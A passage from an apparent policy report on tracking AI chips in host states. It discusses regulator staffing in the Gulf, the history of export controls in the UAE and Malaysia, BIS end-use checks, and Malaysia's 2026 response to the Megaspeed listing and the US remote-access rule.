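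The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) sets separate targets for hiring Emiratis at financial companies. According to the CBUAE, these companies hired 2,901 Emiratis in 2025, against a target of 1,816, and employed 23,364 at the end of the year, 31 percent of their staff. By the end of 2023, the central bank had penalised 13 banks and 32 insurance companies (Al Bustanji, 2024, *145% increase*).

Saudi Arabia promotes "Saudisation" in private companies through a system called Nitaqat. The labour ministry grades companies by the share of Saudis they employ, and a low grade makes it hard to obtain visas for foreign workers. The government has been stricter with its own agencies, at least on paper. In 2017 the civil service ministry told them to stop employing foreigners by 2020. The NRRC later hired international experts, which suggests that agencies can get exceptions where Saudis lack the skills.

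These rules could make it harder for a chip registry to recruit nationals. The government fines companies that miss their quota of Emirati employees, so a data center company has a reason to pay an Emirati who understands both accounting and servers more than the job itself is worth. The registry could ask for an exemption that lets companies count Emiratis they lend to it towards their quotas, but those employees should not inspect the company that lent them.

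A quota also counts the nationals a regulator employs without measuring how much responsibility they have. Many of FANR's Emirati staff were in entry-level jobs in 2011. A better target for a registry would be the share of inspections that nationals lead without help.

### Turnover, knowledge and bad news

Gulf agencies commonly employ foreigners on renewable contracts of one to three years. This lets a government replace weak staff, but an inspector may leave just after learning which operators keep poor records. Contractors take even more with them, since their notes and templates may belong to their firm. A registry's contracts should give it ownership of all working papers, including spreadsheets.

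Foreign experts also have a weak incentive to train their successors, because the better they do it, the sooner they lose their jobs. It helps to give their contracts a fixed end date and make the final payment depend on the successor passing a practical test. The test could be a complete count of the chips in one data hall, which the national deputy leads while the foreign expert only watches.

The knowledge that experts pass on may also stay in one office. In *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats*, Hertog (2010) described Saudi agencies as separate fiefdoms with strong ties to the leadership and weak ties to each other. A chip registry needs import data from customs and connection data from the electricity company, so it can't work that way. Saudi Arabia has since found a partial solution in a legally binding policy that divides tasks between the NRRC and other agencies, which the IAEA's 2023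 team listed as a good practice. A similar policy for chips would remain in force after a foreign expert who knew whom to call at customs had left.

The hardest problem with foreign staff and contractors is getting them to speak candidly. Under the Gulf's sponsorship system, a foreigner's right to residence usually depends on the employer. Someone who loses a job has limited time to find another or leave, often with a family. Jones (2019), in *Adviser to the King*, studied the experts whom Gulf monarchies recruit from leading universities and consulting firms, and concluded that they made rulers more overconfident and more inclined to believe in shortcuts to building a state. Advisers who feared for their contracts tended to hold back bad news.

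Suppose a foreign inspector for a compute registry finds 250 chips missing at a data center owned by the ruler's family or the sovereign wealth fund. The inspector could be deported for reporting the shortfall, and so has a strong incentive to recount until it shrinks. Inspectors who are nationals can't be deported, but they also face pressure because their careers depend on the same people.

Governments could weaken this dependence at little expense. The Emirates already grants some skilled foreigners a renewable ten-year "golden visa" that doesn't require an employer's sponsorship, and Saudi Arabia has a premium residency permit. If every foreign inspector had one, their right to stay would not depend on a manager's goodwill. The registry could also require inspectors to enter each count in a log that their superiors can comment on but not change. Neither measure would protect an inspector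 whom the government itself wants to remove.

### Hiring from the companies under inspection

A registry that hires from cloud companies, server makers or data center operators gets inspectors who know where chips go missing, but those inspectors may not want to embarrass former colleagues or a possible future employer.

The usual remedy for a new inspector's conflicts of interest is a cooling-off period. US federal ethics rules, for example, normally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year. This would work tolerably in Malaysia, where an inspector could cover dozens of other operators during that year. In the Emirates, a former G42 engineer would have little else to inspect. The registry there should recruit from abroad, or limit former G42 engineers to designing inspections and training others.

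Technology companies pay many engineers partly in stock, so a new inspector may own shares in Nvidia or Microsoft. The registry can require its staff to sell such shares before they start, and compensate them for stock they forfeit by leaving their old employer. Restrictions on an inspector's next job are harder to enforce once a foreigner has moved home. Holding back part of the final payment for a year would probably work better than threatening to sue a former inspector abroad.

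Rules can't solve the problem of pay. A government could match private salaries for a few specialists, but probably not for a whole inspectorate. It doesn't need to match them for everyone, because most registry work is bookkeeping, and a customs auditor can learn to read serial numbers in a day. Only a few tasks, such as checking that a server is not a dummy, need someone who knows the hardware.

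Foreign specialists may also be barred from the most sensitive sites. After the Iranian attacks of 2026, the Emirates has good reason to hide where its military computing is. Emirati citizens with security clearance could count those chips and give the foreign specialists the serial numbers and test results but not the location. The count would be somewhat less reliable because the specialists could not see the machines, but that would be better than leaving the sites out of the registry.

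Foreign employees' loyalty to their home country can cause trouble even when they are honest. In 2021 three Americans who had served in US intelligence or the military agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges that their hacking work for an Emirati company had broken American export and computer crime laws. Congress later barred former intelligence employees from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving their jobs. An American chip inspector in Abu Dhabi would face a milder conflict between his employer and his country. If he found that chips had gone to China, he might feel bound to tell Washington even if his contract required secrecy. The registry should resolve this before hiring him by stating which findings it will itself report to the exporting country, and how soon.

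Secondments from other governments avoid several of these problems. An official on loan has a job to return to, so she is freer to give bad news and gains nothing by making herself indispensable. But the lending government's commercial interests still matter. The NRRC has agreements with regulators in China, South Korea and France, and Saudi Arabia invited all three countries to bid for its reactors. KINS also has a contract to help with the licensing of the Saudi research reactor, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the contract was expected to lead to more cooperation. Finland was a more neutral choice because it doesn't make nuclear fuel or the main components of reactors, although its government openly hoped the cooperation would help Finnish companies. The same reasoning favours borrowing chip inspectors from Japan or the EU rather than the United States.

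Such loans work best when the lender also learns something. When STUK signed an agreement with FANR, STUK's head, Jukka Laaksonen, said that Finland was considering Korean reactors and could learn from the Emirates, according to Gulf News' *UAE, Finnish regulators to co-operate in nuclear issues*. Neighbours can also help. World Nuclear News' *UAE, Saudi nuclear regulators strengthen cooperation* reported that FANR offered the NRRC training and workshops in 2020. Even host states that compete for data centers could exchange chip inspectors for joint counts at ordinary commercial sites, because counting chips does not require access to customer lists.

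## Export control assistance to the Emirates and Malaysia

Chip inspectors need a list of what has entered the country, and customs and trade officials would have to supply much of it. In the Emirates and Malaysia, those officials work under strategic trade laws, which control the movement of goods that could help someone build weapons, including many with civilian uses. Neither country had such a law in 2004. The Emirates passed one in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, after a nuclear smuggling scandal that involved both.

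### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also sold enrichment centrifuges to other countries. His network bought and shipped equipment from a base in Dubai and ordered parts from Malaysian factories. The network began to be exposed in 2003, when authorities stopped a large shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The containers bore the label of a Malaysian company, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*. Khan's closest aide worked from Malaysia, where one company supplied aluminium rotors and another made parts for a more advanced centrifuge, according to Lieggi, a weapons proliferation researcher.

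Dubai had attracted this kind of business for decades. Dunne (2012), in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*, explains why: the country was stable, had excellent ports and was close to Iran, foreigners could easily set up a company in a free zone, and no law controlled trade in sensitive goods.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control trade in materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments had to report on their controls to a UN committee. Lieggi notes that most Southeast Asian governments regarded the resolution as an unfunded mandate.

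The first reports did little to speed up export control laws. The Emirates told the committee in December 2004 that it expected to finish a draft law very soon, but took almost three more years to pass one. Malaysia reported that it had no comprehensive export controls on such goods, but said it needed no help. Host states that had to report on their chip registries to a distant committee would probably send similar reports.

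### Why the Emirates passed its law

The United States pressed the Emirates for at least two years before the law passed. In February 2007 the Commerce Department proposed a new category, Country Group C, for "destinations of diversion concern". American companies would have needed licences to export many more kinds of goods to these countries, and the department made clear that the Emirates was the target. Dunne describes this as the tipping point.

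In March the Emirati economy minister said her country was approving a law it had written with the Commerce Department. She was "very confident" that it would keep the Emirates out of the new Country Group C, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). The Export Law Blog reported that American officials soon confirmed this. The law followed in August, six months after the threat, and the United States never had to put the group into force.

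The threat probably explains the timing, and the help explains some of the text. Their effects are hard to separate because the same US department made the threat and provided the help.

Most of the practical work came later. In late September officials from five US departments held a two-day workshop for the Emirati ministries, police and customs staff who would apply the law. The leader of the Emirati team worried that the law would be harder to apply in a country that trades goods than in one that makes them, according to a leaked US cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Within a year the government amended the law in 14 places, which Dunne takes as a sign that it may have rushed the first version. By March 2012 it had still not published the list of controlled goods or the implementing rules, so officials could not fully enforce the law.

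By then the Emirates had its own reason to continue, because it wanted nuclear reactors and foreign suppliers had to be sure that sensitive equipment would not be sent on to Iran. In 2009 it set up the committee whose executive office now licenses trade in such equipment. A new law replaced the first in 2021, and its implementing regulations followed in 2024, according to ATB Legal's *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls*.

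### Why Malaysia took longer

Malaysia's cabinet agreed in October 2005 that the country needed a comprehensive law, according to MITI, the trade ministry. The cabinet did not approve a bill until 26 March 2010. The lower house passed it ten days later, a week before the prime minister attended President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Lieggi calls the bill one of the "house gifts" that leaders brought to the summit. The Malaysian government denied any connection, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) reported.

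Smuggling also gave Malaysia a reason to act. When Dubai tightened its controls, buyers working for Iran and Pakistan sent more goods through Malaysian ports. From August 2008 the United States charged or convicted people in at least six cases involving American military technology that passed through Malaysia, and in 2009 the US ambassador publicly urged the Malaysian government to act faster. The new prime minister, Najib Razak, wanted better relations with Washington and saw Malaysia's weak controls as an obstacle.

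American officials advised Malaysia on its regulations and licensing system, Japan invited Malaysians to its yearly export control seminar, and Germany's export control office supported legal drafting seminars on behalf of the EU. This help probably explains how both houses of parliament could pass a long technical law within six weeks of the cabinet's approval. But the help had been available for years, and it took a summit and a new prime minister to get the law passed. By contrast, the Emirates had faced a specific penalty and acted within months.

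Chip registries could cause another move like the one from Dubai to Malaysia. If Malaysia starts to track chips closely and its neighbours do not, smugglers can set up their front companies in Thailand or Indonesia instead. Host states in the same region should therefore introduce registries at roughly the same time, even if the first versions are crude.

### What an outreach programme does

The main American programme is Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS), which the State Department runs with experts from other agencies. The EU has a similar one, now called the partner-to-partner programme, in which European licensing and customs officials advise their counterparts abroad.

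Both kinds of help usually begin with an assessment. Advisers compare a country's laws and agencies with a standard list of what a trade control system needs. Dunne's list, which is typical, covers a legal framework, licensing procedures, enforcement, and contact with industry. The assessment should show, for example, whether customs is allowed to open a container that is only changing ships, and who decides whether the goods inside need a licence.

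The advisers then help draft the law. They can offer model texts, but local lawyers have to adapt these to the country's courts and penalties. The list of controlled goods is easier to copy. The EU combines the lists of the main international export control groups into one, and a growing number of countries outside the EU have adopted it. A law also needs a "catch-all" clause, which lets officials stop a product that is not on the list if they believe someone will use it in a weapon.

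In the next stage, licensing, an exporter applies for a permit, an official checks the product and the buyer, and specialists advise on difficult cases. In the Emirates, the executive office sends nuclear applications to FANR. Donors can also supply software. The State Department has developed a licensing system called Tracker, which records applications and passes them between agencies.

Trainers teach customs officers to recognise controlled goods by showing them samples and photographs and explaining which tariff codes exporters use and which documents should raise suspicion. AI chips would be hard to recognise this way, because an AI server looks much like any other server and can be declared under the same tariff code. Officers would need the model numbers on the customs declaration and a short list of models to look for.

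The last part is industry outreach, in which officials visit manufacturers, freight companies and banks to explain the law and ask them to report odd orders. A Malaysian server distributor probably knows much better than a customs officer which new customer has no obvious use for a thousand AI chips.

### What the help cost and what auditors found

Between 2003 and 2006, the US State and Energy departments spent about $9 million on export controls in seven countries where the Khan network had allegedly operated. That is about $320,000 per country per year, roughly the cost of one or two American advisers.

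GAO could not tell in 2007 whether the money had made a difference. The State Department had not assessed the risk of proliferation in all the countries concerned, and it had not evaluated the results of its help. The department's Office of Inspector General later recommended giving the whole EXBS finance team direct access to the accounting system, so that they could track the programme's contracts and grants accurately.

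The history of the two laws suggests that donors should budget for a long commitment, because drafting a chip law is probably the easiest part. A workshop takes two days, but the Emirates took more than four years to get from a law to a published control list.

### How well the two systems score

*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough public comparison of trade controls. It ranks 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, using information gathered in 2022 and 2023. The indicators fall under five headings, of which enforcement and the prevention of illicit financing carry the most weight. Countries can lose points for problems such as corruption or breaches of sanctions on North Korea. The average score was 579 out of a possible 1,300.

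| Country | Rank | Total (of 1,300) | International commitment (of 100) | Legislation (of 200) | Monitoring and detection (of 200) | Financing (of 400) | Enforcement (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 36 | 898 | 59 | 200 | 166 | 163 | 312 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 881 | 43 | 198 | 145 | 190 | 305 |
| Brazil | 50 | 793 | 67 | 188 | 159 | 102 | 276 |
| Saudi Arabia | 51 | 791 | 48 | 148 | 137 | 219 | 239 |
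| Thailand | 55 | 776 | 59 | 180 | 153 | 152 | 233 |
| Russia | 123 | 464 | 78 | 188 | 155 | 148 | −105 |

Indonesia came 90th, with 600 points. The Emirates and Malaysia did better than most countries, though neither had an export control law twenty years earlier. Their legislation got full or nearly full marks. But Russia got 188 of 200 points for legislation while it was smuggling in parts for its weapons, so a high score for a law is weak evidence of how a government applies it.

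The enforcement score is more useful, but outsiders have to judge it from public information, and nobody knows what share of smuggling succeeds. The scores can also mislead when the threat changes. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) acknowledged in *A Strategic Challenge* that Russia's wartime purchasing had tested even countries with strong controls. The ranking also relies on information from before the large AI chip smuggling cases, so it is weak evidence of how well Malaysia controls chips.

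Licences, seizures and prosecutions are ambiguous measures, though they seem more direct. The number of licences mostly reflects how much a country trades. According to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, the Emirates has stopped more suspicious cargo since 2007, which could mean better enforcement, more smuggling or both. American courts have handled many of the best-known prosecutions, including the Super Micro case, over an alleged conspiracy to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. A host state with good controls should find some of these cases before the United States does.

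### Is the Emirates a regional leader?

In a July 2026 Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS eased many American export restrictions on the Emirates and called the country "a regional leader" in strategic trade control.

The description is fair when the Emirates is compared with its neighbours. It ranked first in the Gulf in the Peddling Peril Index, well ahead of Bahrain (74th), Qatar (87th), Kuwait (110th) and Oman (143rd).

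American officials have repeatedly named the Emirates among the countries that Russian and Iranian buyers use to evade sanctions. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told the US Senate that the agency had made a record number of checks abroad in 2023, mostly to counter Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries and diversion to China. BIS was still adding companies in the Emirates to its blacklist in September 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a digest of export control news, and added another entry there in October. A few blacklisted companies do not prove that the government is careless, because a port as busy as Dubai's will have some smuggling even if its officials do everything right. Iran alone took 17 percent of the Emirates' re-exports in 2010.

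BIS also had reasons to be generous. In the rule, it praises the Emirates' military cooperation and investments of over $1 trillion in the United States, but gives no figures for seizures or prosecutions. BIS still required licences for AI chips going to companies there that it had not approved, so it did not rely entirely on Emirati controls.

### Export control officers and end-use checks

The United States also sends officials on end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as agreed. Export control officers, who are BIS employees at American embassies and consulates, conduct most of these checks.

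The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped, and the bureau's officers abroad made about 88 percent of them. Each country averaged about 25 checks, which covered everything from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. Malaysia has approved more than 100 data center projects.

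The officers cover large territories. One at the consulate in Dubai advises American companies on trade with the Emirates, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*. BIS has traditionally covered Malaysia from Singapore, where a single officer was responsible for most of Southeast Asia. The agency has asked for money to add 40 officers abroad in fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*. The new officers would help considerably, but they would be spread around the world and chips would be only part of their work.

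The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus, describes the five steps of a check. First, a specialist in the United States picks a risky shipment. Second, the specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges a visit. Third, the officer visits the site and collects evidence. Fourth, the specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves. Fifth, if the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on a watch list and may start an investigation.

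The rating is "favorable" if the buyer is following the rules, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

The auditors found that BIS chose its targets haphazardly. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the agency's main guidelines for choosing targets. A host state's registry could greatly improve this by showing which operators had filed late or reported unexplained losses, so that BIS could send its officers to those operators first.

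A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for checks over five years, or about one in 14,600. At the time of the audit, 99 of the checks were still open in the database and 23 had never taken place. Managers learned of this only from the auditors, because the database could not send reminders. A registry should at least warn its staff automatically when an inspection or an operator's return is overdue.

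### What a check of AI chips can establish

An officer who visits a data center can read the serial numbers on the servers, compare them with the export papers and ask who owns the machines. If the officer also sees the servers running, that is good evidence that the chips were there that day.

Small losses are much harder to find. Take again the imaginary data center with 44,600 chips on its books, of which 250 are missing. Suppose the officer picks serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those chips. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is roughly

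1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the officer checks 30 serial numbers, there is about a 16 percent chance of discovering that anything is wrong. A 95 percent chance would require checking about 530. If a tenth of the chips were missing, 30 would be enough to reach 95 percent. An afternoon's visit can therefore expose a company that has sent much of its stock to China, but will usually miss one that sells a few servers at a time.

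Even this assumes the chips are genuine and the list is complete. Advance notice gives a dishonest company time to borrow servers or set up dummies, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The host state's own inspectors could arrive at an hour's notice, if they have the legal authority, and return the following week. Neither they nor the American officer could tell from the hardware who was renting the chips over the internet.

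### After the border

When someone applies to move an item, a trade control official approves or denies the application, and customs checks the shipment. Once the item has legally reached its buyer, the official usually has no reason to think about it again until someone tries to export it.

Most of what a registry needs to record about a chip happens between its import and its export. Suppose a company in Johor legally imports a thousand AI servers. It sells half of them to a sister company, which moves them to another building and is then bought by an investor in Hong Kong. A company in Shanghai rents the other half, which stay where they are. If nobody applies to export anything, Malaysian trade officials may not hear about these changes. Malaysia's permit requirement of July 2025 would not apply to them either, because it covers AI chips that leave or pass through the country.

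Trade controls could still provide a registry's first record of each chip. The Emirates is better placed than Malaysia to use them this way, because its law covers imports as well as exports. Its executive office could issue import permits for AI servers on condition that the buyer report the serial numbers and the building where the servers are installed within 30 days of delivery, as well as every later sale or move. Malaysia would need to find a similar power in its customs or investment laws, or pass a law to create one.

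The Emirates also has an arrangement with Germany that would suit chips well. When a company in the Emirates orders nuclear-related goods from Germany, the German licensing office sends the buyer's declaration to its Emirati counterpart, which checks it before Germany decides on the licence. If BIS did the same for chips, the host state would learn about each large shipment before it left the factory and, after the expected delivery date, could ask the buyer where the chips were.

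## Malaysia's attempt to find out who imports AI chips

Malaysia began to control exports of American AI chips in July 2025, but it kept no proper record of imports. In November 2026 a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, followed by a stricter American export rule, showed how little the trade ministry, MITI, knew about the chips in the country. On 1 December the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had asked the American government who was importing them.

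### A permit for chips that leave

Early in 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. Since 14 July, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) has required a strategic trade permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or send them through it to another country.

The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so MITI relied on the catch-all clause of the country's 2010 trade law. The clause requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before it ships an unlisted item that it knows or suspects will be misused. MITI said it was still reviewing whether to add the chips to the list.

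Malaysia still requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centers do not have to tell the government who their end users are (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

The permit gives MITI only one part of what a book inventory needs, a record of some of the chips that leave Malaysia. Smugglers don't apply for permits, and because no Malaysian record shows that their chips were ever in the country, nobody notices that they have gone. The permit requirement is still useful at the border, because it gives customs officers a legal reason to hold a crate of AI servers that has no paperwork.

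### The Megaspeed affair

American investigators opened a case on Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was helping Nvidia chips reach buyers in China. The Commerce and Justice departments described some of their work in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) summarises. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

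The case also put pressure on Malaysia, where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix rents space in data centers. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

If that report is correct, one data hall involved at least three companies: YTL owned the building, Speedmatrix ran the servers and Alibaba used them. A registry that recorded only the building's owner would have listed YTL, a respectable Malaysian company, and missed the other two. No Malaysian rule required anyone to report Alibaba's role.

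On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence" against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later MITI said that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and had not cleared the company. It was now checking with customs whether the chips had left Malaysia and, if so, whether they had left legally. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no sign that Megaspeed had moved chips out through Malaysia. A government without import records would be unlikely to see one, so his statement is weak evidence that the chips stayed. By 19 November, however, a deputy minister was promising parliament a review of chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments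 for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

On 23 November BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The official reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). BIS did not say that any chips had been diverted. Suppliers now need a licence to sell the seven companies anything covered by American export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that investigations in the United States and Singapore were still open on 24 November.

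The official listing places three of the companies in Singapore (Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions), one in Thailand (Megaspeed Thailand) and three in Malaysia (Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International). MITI accepts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian. It said that PT Megaspeed was neither a Malaysian entity nor an operator or tenant of a data center in Malaysia, and Tan describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The name supports this, since "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company and Malaysian ones use "Sdn Bhd". BIS may have listed the company under Malaysia because it had used an address there. A registry could avoid such confusion by recording each company's registration number with its name.

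Checking customers against the seven names is also not enough, because a blacklisted company could rent chips through a subsidiary that is not on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a rule in 2025 that would extend its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Malaysia's company register can show such links, and it records Megaspeed as the parent of Speedmatrix, but someone at the data center or the ministry has to check it.

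### The American rule of November 2026

Four days before the listing, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), had taken effect. It matters more for a registry than the listing does because it covers all advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia. The rule requires a licence to send these chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all of which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Transfers within any of these countries also require a licence, so a sale of servers between two companies in Johor may need US approval.

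The licence requirement does not apply to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if certain reports are made. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever exports or transfers the chips must report. Microsoft and Amazon can therefore keep adding chips to their Malaysian data centers without licences, while BIS receives reports on those shipments and licence applications for everyone else's. BIS will probably now know more about new chips in Malaysia than the Malaysian government does, unless the two share their records.

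The second part of the rule covers chips that stay in place while a Chinese company uses them over the internet. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting American chips to Chinese companies from a third country was therefore widespread. Industry estimates in Teoh's article suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity served the Chinese market.

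Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the limit at 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). The TPP of a chip is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

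1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center could therefore provide a Chinese company with at most 757 H100s without a licence, which would fill 95 standard servers of eight chips each. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips, or fewer than 42 servers. At two kilowatts a chip, those would use less than 0.7 of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts. Almost any Chinese company that trains large models in Malaysia will exceed the limit.

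BIS counts "linked" data centers, which share work over a network, as one, so splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily keep an operator below the limit. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in each of two linked halls. Each hall provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they provide 15.8 million, which is above it. The operator also has to know roughly what the customer is doing with the chips, because BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers.

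The control also applies when installed chips change hands or uses. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that switches a data hall from a Japanese customer to a large Chinese one now needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. A registry's record of who uses the chips can therefore become wrong even when the hardware stays the same.

Data centers that already provided more than the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. This threat gives Malaysia a strong reason to start a registry, because a country that cannot show who holds its chips would find it hard to prove that it does not tolerate evasion. A similar threat in 2007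 led the Emirates to pass a law within six months.

The US government says it wants to stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips they may not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Malaysian officials who want changes may therefore need to persuade people outside BIS, which handles the licences.

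### What Johari asked for

Malaysia first sought to clarify the rule. According to Malaysiakini, Johari said on 18 November that the government was seeking details from the US embassy and trade representatives, especially on licences and services to third parties. He said it would inform all 117 approved data center projects once it had official word.

Two weeks later he told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He said he had proposed that the United States supply a list of the companies and data center operators that import Nvidia's processors and other advanced AI chips, as Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) reports. Malaysia would enter these importers in a registry and monitor whether the equipment later went elsewhere.

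Press accounts differ on what kind of registry he has in mind. Free Malaysia Today refers to Malaysia's "own registry", while The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes a public one. Journalists, lenders and foreign governments could check a public registry for mistakes, but thieves could use it to find buildings holding a hundred million dollars' worth of chips. Malaysia could publish the names of registered operators and the approximate number of chips each one holds, and keep serial numbers, hall locations and customer names private.

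The US government now wants to know both whether chips have left Malaysia and who is renting them. Johari's plan is also limited because a list of importers would help to answer only the first question.

Anwar told parliament the same day that he was prepared to accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips there for their own markets. His remarks covered chips made in Malaysia and left open what the country will do about the AI chips it imports.

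The investment figures explain Anwar's caution. The United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, but China and Singapore followed with around RM38 billion each, according to Mustaffa. A registry would be a fairly easy concession for Anwar to make. It would give Washington some of the assurance it wants without excluding Chinese investors, although some of them would dislike the disclosure.

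### Who holds which records

The information Johari wants already exists, but it is spread among several offices and companies.

| Holder | What its records should show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian customs | Declared imports, with the importer, tariff code, value and date | Whether a server contains AI chips, and what happened to it after delivery |
| MITI's permit office | American AI chips that someone has applied to send out since July 2025 | Imports, sales within Malaysia and smuggled chips |
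| The investment authority, MIDA | The 117 approved projects, their investors and some of their tenants | How many chips each site has, and who uses them |
| The company register | Registered companies and their shareholders | What the companies own, and often who is behind a foreign parent |
| Electricity suppliers | Power that each site has booked and used | Which machines use it, and whose they are |
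| Nvidia | Chips it has made, its direct buyers and some facts about its cloud partners' customers | Many later resales and moves |
| BIS | Licence applications and exporters' reports since 19 November 2026 | Most earlier deliveries, and where the chips are now |
| Data center operators | Their own equipment and customers | Often the details of servers that a tenant owns |

Even if every holder handed over these records, they would not provide an inventory of chips. Suppose a company in Johor bought 2,000 H100s in 2024, which arrived in 250 servers. The customs declaration listed a local distributor as the importer and described the goods as data processing machines. MIDA's file on the site gives the building's owner and a planned investment in ringgit. The electricity supplier bills the owner for megawatt-hours, and Nvidia's invoice is made out to the Taiwanese company that built the servers.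 The company in Johor appears in none of these four records, and only Nvidia's invoice gives the number of chips. Serial numbers could link Nvidia's records to the machines in the data center, but the Malaysian authorities have never collected them.

Electricity records can help find data centers, but they are a poor guide to how many chips are inside. The 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, almost 17 times Teoh's figure of 1,400 megawatts for current capacity. At two kilowatts a chip, 1,400 megawatts could power at most 700,000 AI chips, and 23,500 megawatts nearly 12 million. Even 700,000 is far too high, since many of the country's data centers run ordinary cloud services. Operators also book more electricity than they need. One industry source told Mustaffa that they do this to lock in the price, and may profit even if they have to pay a penalty for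 the power they don't use.

MIDA's list is the best starting point for inspections. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November, according to The Business Times. A small team could visit all 55 within a few months and ask each operator to list the chips it owns and its tenants. The operators' records also have weaknesses, but the government would at least have a first count.

### Whether Washington has the list

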